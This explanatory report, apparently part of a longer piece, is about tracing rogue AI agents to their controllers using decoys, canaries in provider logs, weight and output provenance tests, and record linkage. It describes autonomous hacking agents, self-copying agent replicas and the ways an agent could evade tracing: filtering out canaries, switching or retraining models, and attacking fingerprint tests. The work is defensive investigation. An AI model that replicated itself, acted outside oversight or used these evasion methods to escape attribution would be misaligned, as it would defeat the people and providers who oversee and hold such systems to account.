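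Details like these could link accounts much better than the use of ARTEX, a shared tool that IT-Online says 2,557 systems have hosted at some point. Two unrelated users are unlikely to hold the same pool of stolen keys and also have reached the same country on the same list. If two decoys received requests with both details, one operation probably sent them, even if they came from different addresses. The addresses alone might be little help, because some of the captured instructions required agents to send all outgoing traffic through proxies.

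The agents had not necessarily breached every target in their records, according to Cybernews. Amazon judged with moderate confidence that several separate groups linked to China were responsible, based on simplified Chinese in the prompts, Chinese time-zone settings, the choice of targets and the tools. Those signs may help to identify a country, but so many people share them that they can't show that two agents have the same controller.

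### Why a decoy can't easily count its visitors

Symantec's decoy AI service caught a different agent in summer 2026. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) explains that the operators sent their entire working prompt, expecting a real model to carry it out. The prompt came with definitions of about 74 tools for scanning the internet, breaking into websites, copying databases and controlling hacked computers. It allowed the agent to take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person, in a mode the operators called "Skynet". Infosecurity Magazine notes that the decoy didn't run any of the tools, so the capture shows what the operators wanted the agent to do but not what it had achieved elsewhere.

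Most of the 127,000 requests the decoy received were searches for exposed models, attempts to use stolen keys and probes for settings files. Symantec left open how many senders there were and, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, didn't say how many victims the agent had compromised.

Even two requests can be hard to link. A day after the prompt arrived, another address sent the decoy a request to decode a script that installs cryptocurrency-mining software. The prompt also included instructions for its agent to install miners, but so many attackers install them that the shared aim and the timing are weak evidence of one sender.

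The content of requests can sometimes distinguish senders. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) describes three operators whom the security firm Zenity identified between March and May. One sent a 140,000-character message that loaded an attack framework called Strix and aimed it at a French auction site. Another loaded HexStrike AI, a collection of 150 hacking tools. A later request naming the same auction site would be better evidence of a link than another use of HexStrike, which other attackers also use. However, one person can run several tools, so counting distinct prompts could overstate the number of controllers, as counting addresses does.

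### Giving each visitor something different

A decoy can produce better evidence if it gives each visitor something unique. In December 2026, Amazon described an agent that contacted a decoy offering tools for AI systems. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) reports that the agent took 348 milliseconds to pick the tool that supplied fake cloud credentials, and tested them within ten seconds. It then performed 94 actions in 12.7 minutes. Amazon judged with moderate confidence that the agent was autonomous.

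If a decoy issues a credential to only one visitor, anyone who uses it later must have obtained it from that visitor, directly or through others. The link holds even if the address, model or scaffold changes. A unique credential could also have clarified Symantec's case, because finding it in the second request would have tied that request to the first.

A planted credential may take weeks to produce useful evidence. In 2024 the security firm Permiso posted a key to its own cloud account on GitHub and logged model queries. SC Media's *'LLM hijacking' of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that attackers tried the key within minutes, but heavy use began only about 40 days later, with more than 75,000 prompts in two days. Most of the prompts were sexual roleplay, which suggested that someone was using the key to run a chatbot service. One controller may therefore have sent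 prompts written by many customers, and an investigator who grouped accounts by prompt content could have mistaken that controller for several.

AI agents may make up only a small share of a decoy server's visitors. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) planted instructions for language models on a decoy server and measured how quickly visitors responded. In about three months, they recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight potential AI agents, or roughly one in a million. Agents have become far more common in attacks since then, but a decoy still attracts only those that look for exposed services. A rogue agent that pays for its own model and doesn't break into other systems has little reason to contact a decoy.

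### Searching a provider's logs for planted text

Investigators don't have to wait for an agent to visit a decoy if they already know how to reach it. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to trace an agent to its account at a model provider, citing the July intrusion at Hugging Face as a case where it could have helped. An authority, such as a police unit or a platform's abuse team, works with the provider in four steps:

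1. The authority puts distinctive content where the agent will read it. If the agent answers messages, the authority can send it one. Otherwise it has to predict which page or server the agent will visit next.
2. It records when the agent reads the content, then sends a description of the content and a narrow time window to each participating provider.
3. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in that window. The authority doesn't see unrelated customers' sessions.
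4. The provider ranks the matching sessions and identifies their accounts. It can warn or suspend a customer, or give the authority the results for further investigation or legal action.

If the authority plants a canary somewhere the agent never goes, the authority learns nothing, but the mistake doesn't implicate anyone else. A decoy server avoids some of the guesswork because the agent comes to it and the server's log records the time of the visit.

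The simplest canary is lexical, meaning the provider searches for an exact string. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a made-up reference code, RMA-7T4Q19, in a message to customer support. A long random code will almost never appear in another session by chance, but the match fails if the agent's software removes or rewrites the code before the model sees it. This can happen without any intent to hide, for example when the software summarises a long page.

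A semantic canary is a property of the content, such as its subject, tone or layout. It can survive rewording because the provider detects it with a trained classifier instead of searching for a string. For example, a paraphrase still shows that a caller is angry. An agent trying to persuade that caller needs to know about the anger, so removing that information should make the agent worse at its task.

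A single property, such as an angry caller, can't identify a session because many callers are angry. The authority therefore secretly picks several properties from a long list, and the provider looks for sessions that contain most of them. If the authority picks five properties that each occur independently in 20% of ordinary sessions, about one ordinary session in 150 would contain at least four. Real properties often occur together, though, so the provider has to measure the false-match rate on its own traffic.

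### How often the provider would find the right session

Chocron and colleagues tested canaries in three settings:

- **Conversations:** They used a Qwen model to generate 200,000 conversations of twelve messages each, and had a list of 30 writing patterns to plant in them.
- **Web pages:** They planted canaries in pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked pages.
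- **Hacking:** A small Qwen agent tried to break into fifteen practice websites, where it read pages that contained canaries.

When nothing filtered the agent's input, the researchers recovered every code they had planted as a lexical canary in the conversations and practice websites. When software used a language model to extract the main content of web pages, each of the eight types of visible code with reported results survived more than 60% of the time. The researchers had tested 30 types, so the others may have done worse.

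For semantic canaries, the table shows results with five planted properties. The provider required at least three of them for conversations and four in the other settings. The last column is the detection rate without rewriting divided by the false-match rate.

| Setting | Found without rewriting | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions that matched | Likelihood ratio |
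|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% | 64 |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% | 9 |
| Hacking | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% | 27 |

These false-match rates are too high for one search to identify an account. If 10,000 unrelated accounts each had one conversation in the time window, about 150 would match by chance. A second search with newly chosen properties would leave about two of the 150, and a third would probably leave none. The agent's account would match all three times in about 90% of cases if it read each canary and nobody rewrote the text. The calculation assumes chance matches are independent, which may not hold for a customer whose ordinary work involves many of the listed properties.

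A stricter rule that requires at least six of nine planted properties also helps. With it, the provider found 79% of marked conversations and wrongly matched 0.2% of unmarked ones. This gives a likelihood ratio of 395, and a search of 10,000 conversations would produce about 20 false matches.

The hacking figures are less certain than the others because they come from only 150 unmarked sessions, and the researchers chose the detection setting after seeing how several settings had performed. In both the hacking and web tests, the marked examples were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may partly explain why the classifier found more properties in them.

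Nobody has yet tested the method on a provider's real logs. Chocron and colleagues timed searches for exact codes in sets of 2,000 to 13,000 sessions and found that the time grew in proportion to the number of sessions. Searching the provider's stored tokens was about twice as fast as searching ordinary text. A large provider may have far more sessions in a window, but it can divide the search among many machines. Semantic canaries require more computation because the provider must run a classifier on every session. Chocron and colleagues argue that this is practical because providers already run similar checks for safety.

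### What avoiding a canary costs the agent

An agent can't replace a canary that it doesn't know about, so its main way to avoid one is to filter everything it reads. In the hacking test, the agent broke into 46% of the practice websites without a filter, 27% with a filter that removed tracking codes, and 9% with one that looked specifically for canaries. On average, a successful break-in would take about two attempts without a filter, four with the first filter, and eleven with the second. Even with the stricter filter, 77% of the codes in filenames still reached the model.

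The evidence that removing semantic canaries makes an agent less successful is more mixed. In tests by Chocron and colleagues, targeted rewriting reduced the agent's success rate from 39% to 17% when they planted six properties and from 31% to 9% when they planted seven. But with five properties, the number used in the table above, the agent succeeded slightly more often with rewriting (25%) than without it (21%). That comparison used only 28 sessions, so the difference may be due to chance, but it doesn't show that the rewriting that cut detection from 96% to 71% also made the agent less successful.

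The hacking test's measure of the loss is also flawed, because the agent could already break into the websites before the researchers added the semantic properties. When rewriting reduced the agent's success, the small Qwen model doing the rewriting had probably damaged something else on the page. A more capable model might remove the properties with less damage.

The conversation test gives somewhat better evidence. With nine planted properties, targeted rewriting reduced detection from 100% to 85%, but it also removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers from the messages and more than doubled their length. A scammer's agent would probably make serious mistakes if it lost over a quarter of the names and numbers in its victims' messages.

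An agent could instead discard any session that might contain a canary. Because it wouldn't know which properties the authority had chosen, it would have to discard many ordinary sessions too. In the tests, this meant discarding 84% of unmarked conversations, 46% of web pages and 43% of hacking sessions. At 84%, the agent would have to start about six conversations for every one it kept.

### When one canary appears in several accounts

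Chocron and colleagues designed their method to find one account, but the same search could link several. Suppose one copy of an agent reads a planted code and saves it in a memory file that nine other copies load. If all ten copies then send the file to a model, each through its own account, the code will appear in ten accounts' logs. The account where it appears first probably belongs to the copy that read the original.

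ARTEX already shares information in a similar way within one installation. Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* says that ARTEX's worker agents save what they discover in a common database, which a planning agent reads before assigning the next task. A code that one worker saved could therefore reach the model again through another agent's request.

Copies may not load the shared memory for days, so providers would need to search a longer period to find these links. Lexical canaries suit longer searches better because a random code stays unique however many sessions the provider searches, while a semantic canary with a 1.5% false-match rate would wrongly match 15,000 out of a million conversations. An agent that summarises a page in its notes may also lose the page's tone or layout but keep a code that looks useful, such as a password.

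A planted code can also reach accounts unrelated to the agent. If it is on a public page, a shopping assistant might read it, a security firm's scanner might send it to a model for analysis, or a researcher might paste it into a chatbot. If 60% of the agent's accounts send the code to a provider within a week, and one in 10,000 unrelated accounts does too, a match has a likelihood ratio of 6,000. If a popular website copies the page and 1% of unrelated accounts send the code as a result, the ratio falls to 60.

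Serving a different code on each visit reduces this risk, because each code starts with only one reader. A code can still spread if that reader publishes its notes or quotes the code in an email that someone else's assistant reads. Before treating a match as a link between accounts, the investigator should ask the provider where the code appears in the session. A code found in a private memory file that other suspected accounts also hold is much better evidence than one found in a web page the agent has just opened.

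If an agent uses stolen keys, the provider's search leads to the victims' accounts, but the canary can still show that one agent is using several victims' keys. It could also help separate buyers who share an LLM Mixer, because only requests from agents that have received the planted text should contain it.

The protocol works for open models hosted by a commercial provider, but it fails when an agent runs its own model, as Palisade's Qwen replicas did. Investigators would then have to rely on planted content that leads to a visible action, such as a password to a decoy server. If one copy reads the password and another later uses it, the decoy records the second copy's connection, whichever model it runs.

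## Comparing model weights and model outputs

An agent that runs its own model keeps its canaries out of providers' logs, but every copy of the agent then needs the model's weights. Training leaves patterns in the weights that survive a good deal of alteration. Investigators can look for these patterns in the weight files, or in the model's answers if they can query it. Either comparison can show that two accounts run related models. How strongly this links the accounts depends mostly on how many other people have the same model.

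### What a host can see of the weights

A machine has to load the weights into memory before it can run the model. Hosts don't normally read their customers' memory, and confidential computing can prevent them from doing so by encrypting the memory with keys that never leave the processor. Some GPUs, including the H100, support confidential computing. Hospitals and banks use it for ordinary privacy reasons, so its use isn't suspicious in itself.

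The weights also have to be copied to the machine, where they are usually stored on disk. A host can read the file if the customer hasn't encrypted it, and can often measure the size of the transfer even if the file is encrypted. The size depends on the number of weights and the bits used for each. A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, or 13.5 GB at 4 bits.

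Real compressed files are somewhat larger, because they also store numbers needed to restore the weights. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a 4-bit version of Mistral-7B that takes up 4.4 GB, while a model of that class takes up roughly 15 GB at 16 bits. At the same size per weight, a 27-billion-weight model would need about 16 GB.

A 54 GB transfer can therefore suggest which models a customer might be running, but it can't distinguish between versions of one model. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, changes the values of the weights but normally not their number. An agent's private version of Qwen would be the same size as the public one.

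A host that can read the weight file needs only a small part of it. The modelDNA tool reads 100 to 300 MB of a model with 7 billion weights, which takes about two minutes and doesn't require a GPU. It samples the same positions in every model of the same shape and saves the result as a fingerprint of about 1.5 MB. Two hosts could compare fingerprints without exchanging the weights. At two minutes per account, one computer could check 20,000 accounts in about 28 days, or 28 computers could do it in about a day.

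### Finding identical copies

Exact hashes work on weight files as they do on code. When Palisade's Qwen agent copied its own weights to another machine, a host with access to both disks could have matched the two files by their hash. The same hash would also have matched the copy of any other customer who had downloaded the same file.

A weight file contains hundreds of tensors (tables of numbers), and a host can hash each one separately. This finds partial matches when training has changed only some tensors. It also helps with adapters, small files of adjustments that some people load alongside an unchanged public model. A shared private adapter is much stronger evidence of a link between two accounts than a shared public model.

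Any change to a tensor changes its hash, and converting a file from 16-bit to 4-bit weights changes almost every tensor and takes little computing. Matching hashes from a private file are therefore excellent evidence of a shared source, but differing hashes are only weak evidence against one.

### Testing whether two models share ancestry

Training starts from random numbers, and a model retains traces of them however long the training continues. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use these traces to test whether two models descend from the same starting point. Their null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that the models began from independent random numbers. Two models trained on the same data still count as independent if they started separately.

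The test uses the hidden units in each block of the model. A hidden unit is a small component with its own row of weights, and each of the 32 blocks in a Llama-7B model has 11,008 of them. Their order is arbitrary, because training treats them all alike. If two models are independent, unit 1 in one has no particular reason to resemble unit 1 in the other. If one is a fine-tuned copy of the other, it does. The test has four steps:

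1. It measures the similarity between every unit in a block of one model and every unit in the same block of the other, then pairs them off so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
2. It calculates the Spearman rank correlation between each unit's number and its partner's number: r = 1 − 6Σd²/(h(h² − 1)), where d is the difference between the two numbers and h is the number of units.
3. It converts r into a p-value, the chance that independent models would have a correlation at least that high. To do so it calculates t = r√((h − 2)/(1 − r²)) and compares it with Student's t-distribution with h − 2 degrees of freedom.
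4. It combines the blocks' p-values by Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms and works out how often chance alone would produce so low a total.

In a block of five units, if units 1 to 5 pair with units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation, r, is 0.9. If they pair with 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, the sum is 26 and r is −0.3. With so few units, even a correlation of 0.9 has a p-value of about 0.02. With 11,008 units, a correlation of just 0.1 would occur by chance less than once in 10²⁴ tests.

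Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the Llama-7B design, which form 210 pairs. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to store. One of the related models, Llemma, was made by training Llama 2 on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the number used in its original training. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and the test did not classify them as related.

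The p-values are exact only if nobody has rearranged the model to defeat the test. Someone can renumber the hidden units without affecting the model's answers, but corresponding units in the two models then no longer have the same numbers. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version that pairs the units twice, using two different signals from each unit, and checks whether the pairings agree. Renumbering affects both pairings equally, so it doesn't change how well they agree. This version has no mathematical guarantee, but its results for the 141 independent model pairs were distributed as valid p-values should be. It still detected a Llama 2 descendant after the researchers replaced the hidden units in any one of its 32 blocks and retrained them from scratch.

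*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a faster method that also works when the hidden units have been renumbered. For each block, the method multiplies the weights leading into the hidden units by those leading out, subtracts a pattern found in all trained models of this type, and compares what is left across models. Related models should score near 1 and independent ones near 0. The table gives average scores for small test models with about 30 million weights.

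| How the second model was made | Average score |
|---|---|
| Compressed to 6 or 8 bits per weight | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned with an adapter, then merged with it | 0.998 |
| Trained further for one pass through the data | 0.980 |
| Pruned, with 30% to 70% of the weights removed | 0.937 |
| Trained from scratch to imitate the first model's answers | 0.002 |
| Trained independently | 0.003 |

The method also worked on full-size public models. Two lightly modified descendants of Llama 2 scored above 0.99, and CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. Seven independent models of the same design all scored 0.0004 or lower.

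That gap is wide, but seven independent models are too few to establish a low error rate. Thakur and Khoury call a pair related if it scores higher than every independent model in the comparison set. With n independent models, the formal p-value can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), which is one in eight here. An investigator would need 999 independent models of the same design to reach a p-value of one in 1,000, and for most designs far fewer exist.

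The benchmark for modelDNA is also small. In Bin Adil and Aamir's test, modelDNA identified the right parent for all 13 derived models and wrongly linked none of the 107 unrelated pairs. The true rate of false links could still be almost 3%, so the benchmark alone can't support a likelihood ratio above about 36.

An investigator should rely more on tests that compare individual units or weights than on coarse summaries of the weights. In 2025 an anonymous group used such a summary to accuse Huawei of deriving its Pangu model from Alibaba's Qwen. The spread of certain weights varied from layer to layer in a similar way in both models, with a correlation of 0.927, while unrelated models usually have a correlation of 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied the claim. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) argues that such summaries often fail to tell models apart.

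### Questioning the model

Investigators who can't read the weights may still be able to query the model. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give two models the same random prompts and count how often both produce the same next token. They then check whether the suspected parent matches the tested model significantly more often than a set of control models does.

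With 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the reported relationships were correct, and 80% to 90% of the real ones were found. Choosing prompts on which the known models disagreed cut the number needed to 500 without reducing accuracy. With only four control models, the share of correct reports fell to 55% in a set of general-purpose models and below 10% in a more varied set. Two medical models may agree simply because both are medical, so they would look related if the control set contained no medical models.

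Changing the prompt format can make this test little better than guessing. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, repeated it and three other output tests on 56 public models. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a related pair scores higher than an unrelated one, so guessing gives 0.5. The next-token test had an AUC of 0.988 when every model received plain text, but 0.556 when each model received prompts in its own recommended format. An agent's scaffold puts its own instructions around every prompt, so an investigator should expect conditions like the second case.

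Stemma uses multiple-choice questions instead, so that differences in wording matter less. It selects 40 questions that the original model consistently and confidently gets wrong, and that an unrelated model rarely answers the same way. Shared mistakes are better evidence of a common source than shared correct answers, as with errors in memory files. In one example, a descendant of Qwen-2.5-7B gave the original's answer to 39 of the 40 questions, while a separately trained Qwen model did so for 10.

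An investigator asks the suspect model each question four times, changing the order of the options each time, for a total of 160 queries. Zhang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.967. When they set the threshold to wrongly match 1% of unrelated pairs, the test identified 87.8% of related pairs, so a match has a likelihood ratio of about 88 for shared ancestry. At that threshold, about 100 of 10,000 accounts running unrelated models would match by mistake.

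The test also found 93.5% of related pairs, at the same error rate, when the researchers changed the system prompt, the sampling settings or the documents supplied with each question. Part of this task was easier, since many of those pairs were one model under two configurations. The researchers didn't test a model whose owner had deliberately changed its answers to the questions.

Further training can affect a model's answers more than its ancestry does. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama's predictions differed more from those of its ancestor, Llama 2, than the predictions of two independent models did. Their weight test still identified the relationship easily.

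Other researchers are trying to make output tests less dependent on fixed questions. *AdaptPrint* (2026) bases new questions on the model's earlier answers. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) alters each query slightly and compares how two models' answers change. Both papers report better results than earlier methods.

For all these tests, investigators have to put chosen questions to the model. That is easy if a copy has left its model open to the internet, or if they have lawfully obtained the weights and can run them. It is harder if they can reach the model only by writing to the agent, which may not answer 160 multiple-choice questions from a stranger. They can't use text the agent has already written for its own purposes instead, because these tests compare answers to the same questions.

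### Thousands of customers share the same model

Even a perfect ancestry test does little to link accounts that run a popular model. Suppose 20,000 of a host's customers run their own models, and 30% of them use some version of Qwen. If all 50 of an agent's accounts also use Qwen, the test would pick out those 50 along with about 6,000 honest customers. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.3, or about 3.3, and GPU activity would add little to it.

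The table shows how the value of a match depends on who else could have the model.

| Model the copies run | Who else might have it | How well a match links accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Popular open model | Thousands of honest customers | Poorly |
| Little-known public fine-tune | Anyone who found and downloaded it | Moderately, if few customers use it |
| Private fine-tune | Anyone the agent or its source gave it to | Very well |
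| Weights stolen from a laboratory | The laboratory, the thief and any buyers | Very well, unless the weights become public |
| Model hosted by a provider | All the provider's customers | Poorly |

An ancestry test will find that a private fine-tune is related to every other version of the same public model, so a match doesn't show that two accounts share the fine-tune. To check for that, investigators can subtract the public model's weights from those of each suspect model and compare the differences. Bin Adil and Aamir note that separate fine-tuning runs usually change the weights in almost unrelated directions. If two accounts' models differ from the public one in the same way, they probably share more than the public model.

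The same subtraction can reveal the recipe of a merge, a model made by blending the weights of several others. One public merge blended three models in proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and modelDNA recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 from fingerprints alone. If two accounts held unpublished merges with the same unusual proportions, the match would be hard to explain by chance.

Two otherwise unconnected models can still differ from the base model in similar ways if both started from the same public fine-tune. In that merge, the changes in two of the three ingredient models had a correlation of 0.987. Investigators should therefore subtract the weights of the closest public relative, not just those of the original base model. That relative may be hard to find, because the model-sharing site Hugging Face had about 2.9 million repositories in July 2026. Bin Adil and Aamir also cite an earlier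 measurement that more than 60% of the site's models have no parent model listed.

Compression can also hide a light fine-tune. In the modelDNA benchmark, one fine-tuned Llama 2 model had a similarity of 0.9998 to its parent, where 1 means identical. The 4-bit copy of Mistral had a similarity of 0.998 to its original. Compression had changed Mistral more than fine-tuning had changed the Llama 2 model, so a host might not be able to tell a compressed private version from a compressed public one.

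A match with weights stolen from a laboratory is easier to interpret, because honest cloud customers shouldn't have them. The laboratory could give hosts hashes and fingerprints to search for without handing over the model. It could also prepare a set of Stemma questions, which requires detailed probabilities that only someone with the original model can calculate. Investigators could use these questions to test a suspected copy that they can query but not inspect.

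That advantage disappears if the weights become public. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, descends from Llama 2. Since anyone could download the leaked file, finding it on two machines wouldn't show that they had the same controller. Private sales would cause the same problem on a smaller scale. An agent could also deliberately weaken the evidence by publishing its own fine-tune, although that would let others use and study it.

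An agent that uses a hosted model has no weights on its machines to compare. An output test could show that it uses a particular company's model, but that wouldn't distinguish it from the company's other customers. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model. If the agent used a model fine-tuned this way, the provider's records would show which accounts use that model, so a statistical test would be unnecessary.

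### When copies keep training

Palisade's replicas carried the same weights from machine to machine, and identical files can't show which copy came first. If copies continued to train, their weights would gradually diverge, and the differences might show the order in which the copies separated.

Suppose an agent's model goes through one round of training before the agent copies itself. One branch has two more rounds and becomes model C. The other has one more round, splits, and has a final round on each side, which produces models A and B. If every round changes the weights by the same amount in an unrelated direction, the models' differences from the public original would have these similarities:

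| Pair | Rounds in common, out of three | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 0.67 |
| A and C | 1 | 0.33 |
| B and C | 1 | 0.33 |

An investigator could infer that A and B separated after C split off. Real training would be messier, because later rounds may partly undo changes from earlier ones and copies may learn from similar experiences.

Similarity alone doesn't show which of two models is the parent. Neither Zhu and colleagues' test nor Thakur and Khoury's can distinguish a parent and child from two siblings. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) set out the task of recovering a whole family tree, including each model's parent, from weights alone.

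*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) infers which model descends from which using the probabilities that models assign to text. A model usually assigns higher probabilities to examples it trained on, and a fine-tuned child inherits some of this from its parent. If model B assigns high probabilities to both its own training examples and model A's, while A does so only for its own, B probably descends from A. The researchers tested their methods on 25 family trees. For a rogue agent, saved transcripts would be obvious candidates for the training examples, but investigators would also need to run each model or see its probabilities.

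A merged model would not fit the tree, because it has more than one parent. With most of a rogue population's models missing, an investigator could also easily mistake a distant ancestor for a direct parent. When Bin Adil and Aamir left a model's true parent off the list of candidates, their method attributed 44% of its weights to a grandparent.

A copy that runs an unrelated model is not part of the original model's family tree, and this break could happen in the first generation. Palisade's Claude and GPT agents, for example, set up copies that ran Qwen.

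### What changing the weights costs

Defeating a hash is cheap, but training away the signs of a model's ancestry can be very expensive. Llemma's 750 billion extra tokens of training didn't remove them. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token, and an H100 might manage 400 trillion calculations a second in practice. At October's rate of $2.74 an hour per H100, that much training would cost about $60,000 for a 7-billion-weight model, the price of renting a server with eight H100s for 114 days. A 27-billion-weight model would cost almost four times as much.

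Training a new model from scratch does remove the ancestry. By the same calculation, training a 7-billion-weight model on 2 trillion tokens, as many as Llama 2 used, would cost about $160,000, not counting failed attempts and data collection. The new model would also be only as good as the agent's data and budget allowed. Training it to imitate the old model might take less data, but an output test might still connect the two. Zhang and colleagues count such imitations as related models in their benchmark.

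A targeted attack may reduce performance less. Thakur and Khoury altered small test models to hide their ancestry and measured how much worse they became at their task. Performance fell by 1.5% when the score was brought down to the threshold, and by 12% when it was brought reliably below. The researchers tried one attack on simple networks, so these figures may not apply to large language models or to other tests.

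A base model's ancestry is hard to remove from its weights, but an agent that runs a public model can easily switch to a different one. Downloading the new model might cost about $108 through Decodo's proxies, while a direct download would be free. The agent would lose time testing its scaffold with the new model, and some ability if the new model were weaker.

Replacing a private fine-tune takes more work, because the agent has to repeat the training on a different base model. The computing may still be cheap, since fine-tuning a 27-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens would cost about $31 by the same calculation, less than the illustrative $100 for a new account. The agent would need to have kept its training examples, and every copy would have to receive the new weights. Any copy still running the old weights would remain linked to the accounts investigators had already found.

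Stolen weights are hardest to replace when they are much more capable than any public model. The agent could switch to a public model in minutes, but it would lose the stolen model's additional abilities.

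## Combining the evidence and deciding which accounts belong together

Stolen weights might link two accounts almost by themselves, but most other matches can't, so investigators have to combine several. Suppose a group of hosts has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 200 belong to one agent population. Investigators have confirmed one of the 200 and are looking at another account that resembles it. Before they take the resemblance into account, the chance that the second account belongs to the same population is 199 in 999,999, or odds of about 1 to 5,000.

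The two accounts turn out to have the same connection fingerprint, similar scaffold code and the same order of actions. Each match multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

| Evidence added | Likelihood ratio | Odds that the account is the agent's | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 5,000 | 0.02% |
| Connection fingerprint | 18 | 1 to 278 | 0.4% |
| Scaffold | 95 | 1 to 2.9 | 25% |
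| Order of actions | 300 | 103 to 1 | 99% |

Multiplying the ratios for the three matches gives 18 × 95 × 300, or 513,000. Linkage programs usually add the logarithms of the ratios instead (*Analysis of Linked Files*, 2024), which gives the same answer.

An investigator who lists only the details that match, and leaves out those that differ, will overstate the case for a link. If the accounts differ in five details and each mismatch has a likelihood ratio of 0.7, as different payment cards might, the odds fall to about 17 to 1 and the probability to 95%.

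### When one cause produces several matches

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the matches are independent given whether the accounts share a controller. *Fast Bayesian Record Linkage With Record-Specific Disagreement Parameters* (2020) notes that Fellegi and Sunter made this assumption in their method.

A shared scaffold can easily make the three matches dependent. The scaffold opens the agent's connections and may also fix the order of its API calls, so anyone who installs it could get the same fingerprint and call order. If the scaffold fully explains those two matches, they add no evidence, and only the scaffold match's ratio of 95 counts. The odds that the accounts belong together are then 95 to 5,000, a probability of about 2%. If the three matches were independent, they would make the link nearly certain.

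A host can find out which by counting matches between accounts it knows are unrelated. The table assumes a million pairs of such accounts, with fingerprints matching in 5% of pairs, scaffolds in 0.2% and the order of actions in 0.3%.

| Details that match | Pairs expected if the matches are independent | Pairs expected if the scaffold causes the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | 2,000 | 2,000 |
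| Scaffold and fingerprint | 100 | 2,000 |
| Scaffold and order of actions | 6 | 2,000 |
| All three | Fewer than 1 | 2,000 |

The difference is so large that a much smaller sample would show it, but the sample has to include customers who run agents. A host that compared only online shops and payroll firms would find no shared scaffolds, so it would learn nothing about their effects.

Real counts will probably fall between the two columns. The host can measure how often the later matches occur among only those pairs that already share the scaffold. Suppose that, among these pairs, 90% of the agent's and 60% of unrelated ones also share a fingerprint. The fingerprint's ratio is then 1.5 instead of 18. If the order of actions has a ratio of 2 by the same method, the product is 95 × 1.5 × 2, or 285, and the probability is about 5%.

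Investigators can also use accounts they have already confirmed to test what determines the order of the agent's actions. If the agent rewrote its scaffold in some of these accounts and the order stayed the same, something other than the scaffold code, such as the agent's memory, probably determines it.

Mismatches can have a common cause as well. *A hierarchical Bayesian approach to record linkage and population size problems* (2010) warns that a single cause may make two records of the same person disagree in several fields, which would make the estimated probabilities meaningless. An agent that invents a new customer changes the name, card, phone number, email and address together. The five mismatches in the example may all come from that one decision. Counting them as one mismatch leaves the probability at 99%, compared with 95% when counting them as five.

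Research on ordinary records suggests that dependence doesn't always matter. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), a survey of record linkage, describes 2019 tests in which models that allowed for dependence were more accurate than models that ignored it when the details identified people poorly, but about as accurate when the details identified them well. However, a program can sort pairs correctly while greatly overstating how certain each result is, and a host needs to know how certain a link is before deciding whether to suspend a customer.

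Until a host has measured how much the indicators depend on each other, it is safer to group them by likely cause and count only the strongest in each group. In the example, that leaves only the scaffold's ratio of 95. A shared payment card has a different cause, so its ratio can be multiplied by the scaffold's. A ratio of 3,000 for the card, which allows for the chance that someone planted the match, would raise the combined ratio to 285,000 and the probability to 98%.

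### From pairs to groups

If accounts A and B have the same controller, and so do B and C, then A and C must too. The result for one pair can therefore settle another, as *New Methods for Small Area Estimation with Linkage Uncertainty* (2017) points out. Fellegi and Sunter's original method classifies each pair separately, without accounting for this. Statisticians later added a step that allows each record to match only one record in the other list. This works when each person appears at most once in each list. But an agent may have fifty accounts at each of two hosts, in which case this step would discard most of the true links.

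Investigators can treat the accounts as a graph, as SynchroTrap did at Facebook, with a point for each account and a line between any two that match strongly enough. Accounts connected by lines, directly or through other accounts, form one group.

Grouping accounts by shared indicators risks chaining unrelated accounts together. Suppose 40 of the agent's accounts and 400 strangers' accounts use one gateway that resells stolen model access. If a shared gateway counts as a link, all 440 end up in one group. If one of the strangers pays for their own account and a company's 300 accounts with the same card, those 300 join too, although none of them has ever used the gateway.

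Chaining happens even when false matches are very rare. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so a false-match rate of one in a million produces about 500,000 false links. Each link involves two accounts, so each account has about one false link on average. The mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed in 1960 that random links begin to connect items into one enormous group at about this average.

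| False matches per million unrelated pairs | Average false links per account | Share of all accounts in the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Under 0.01% |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 31% |
| 2 | 2 | 80% |

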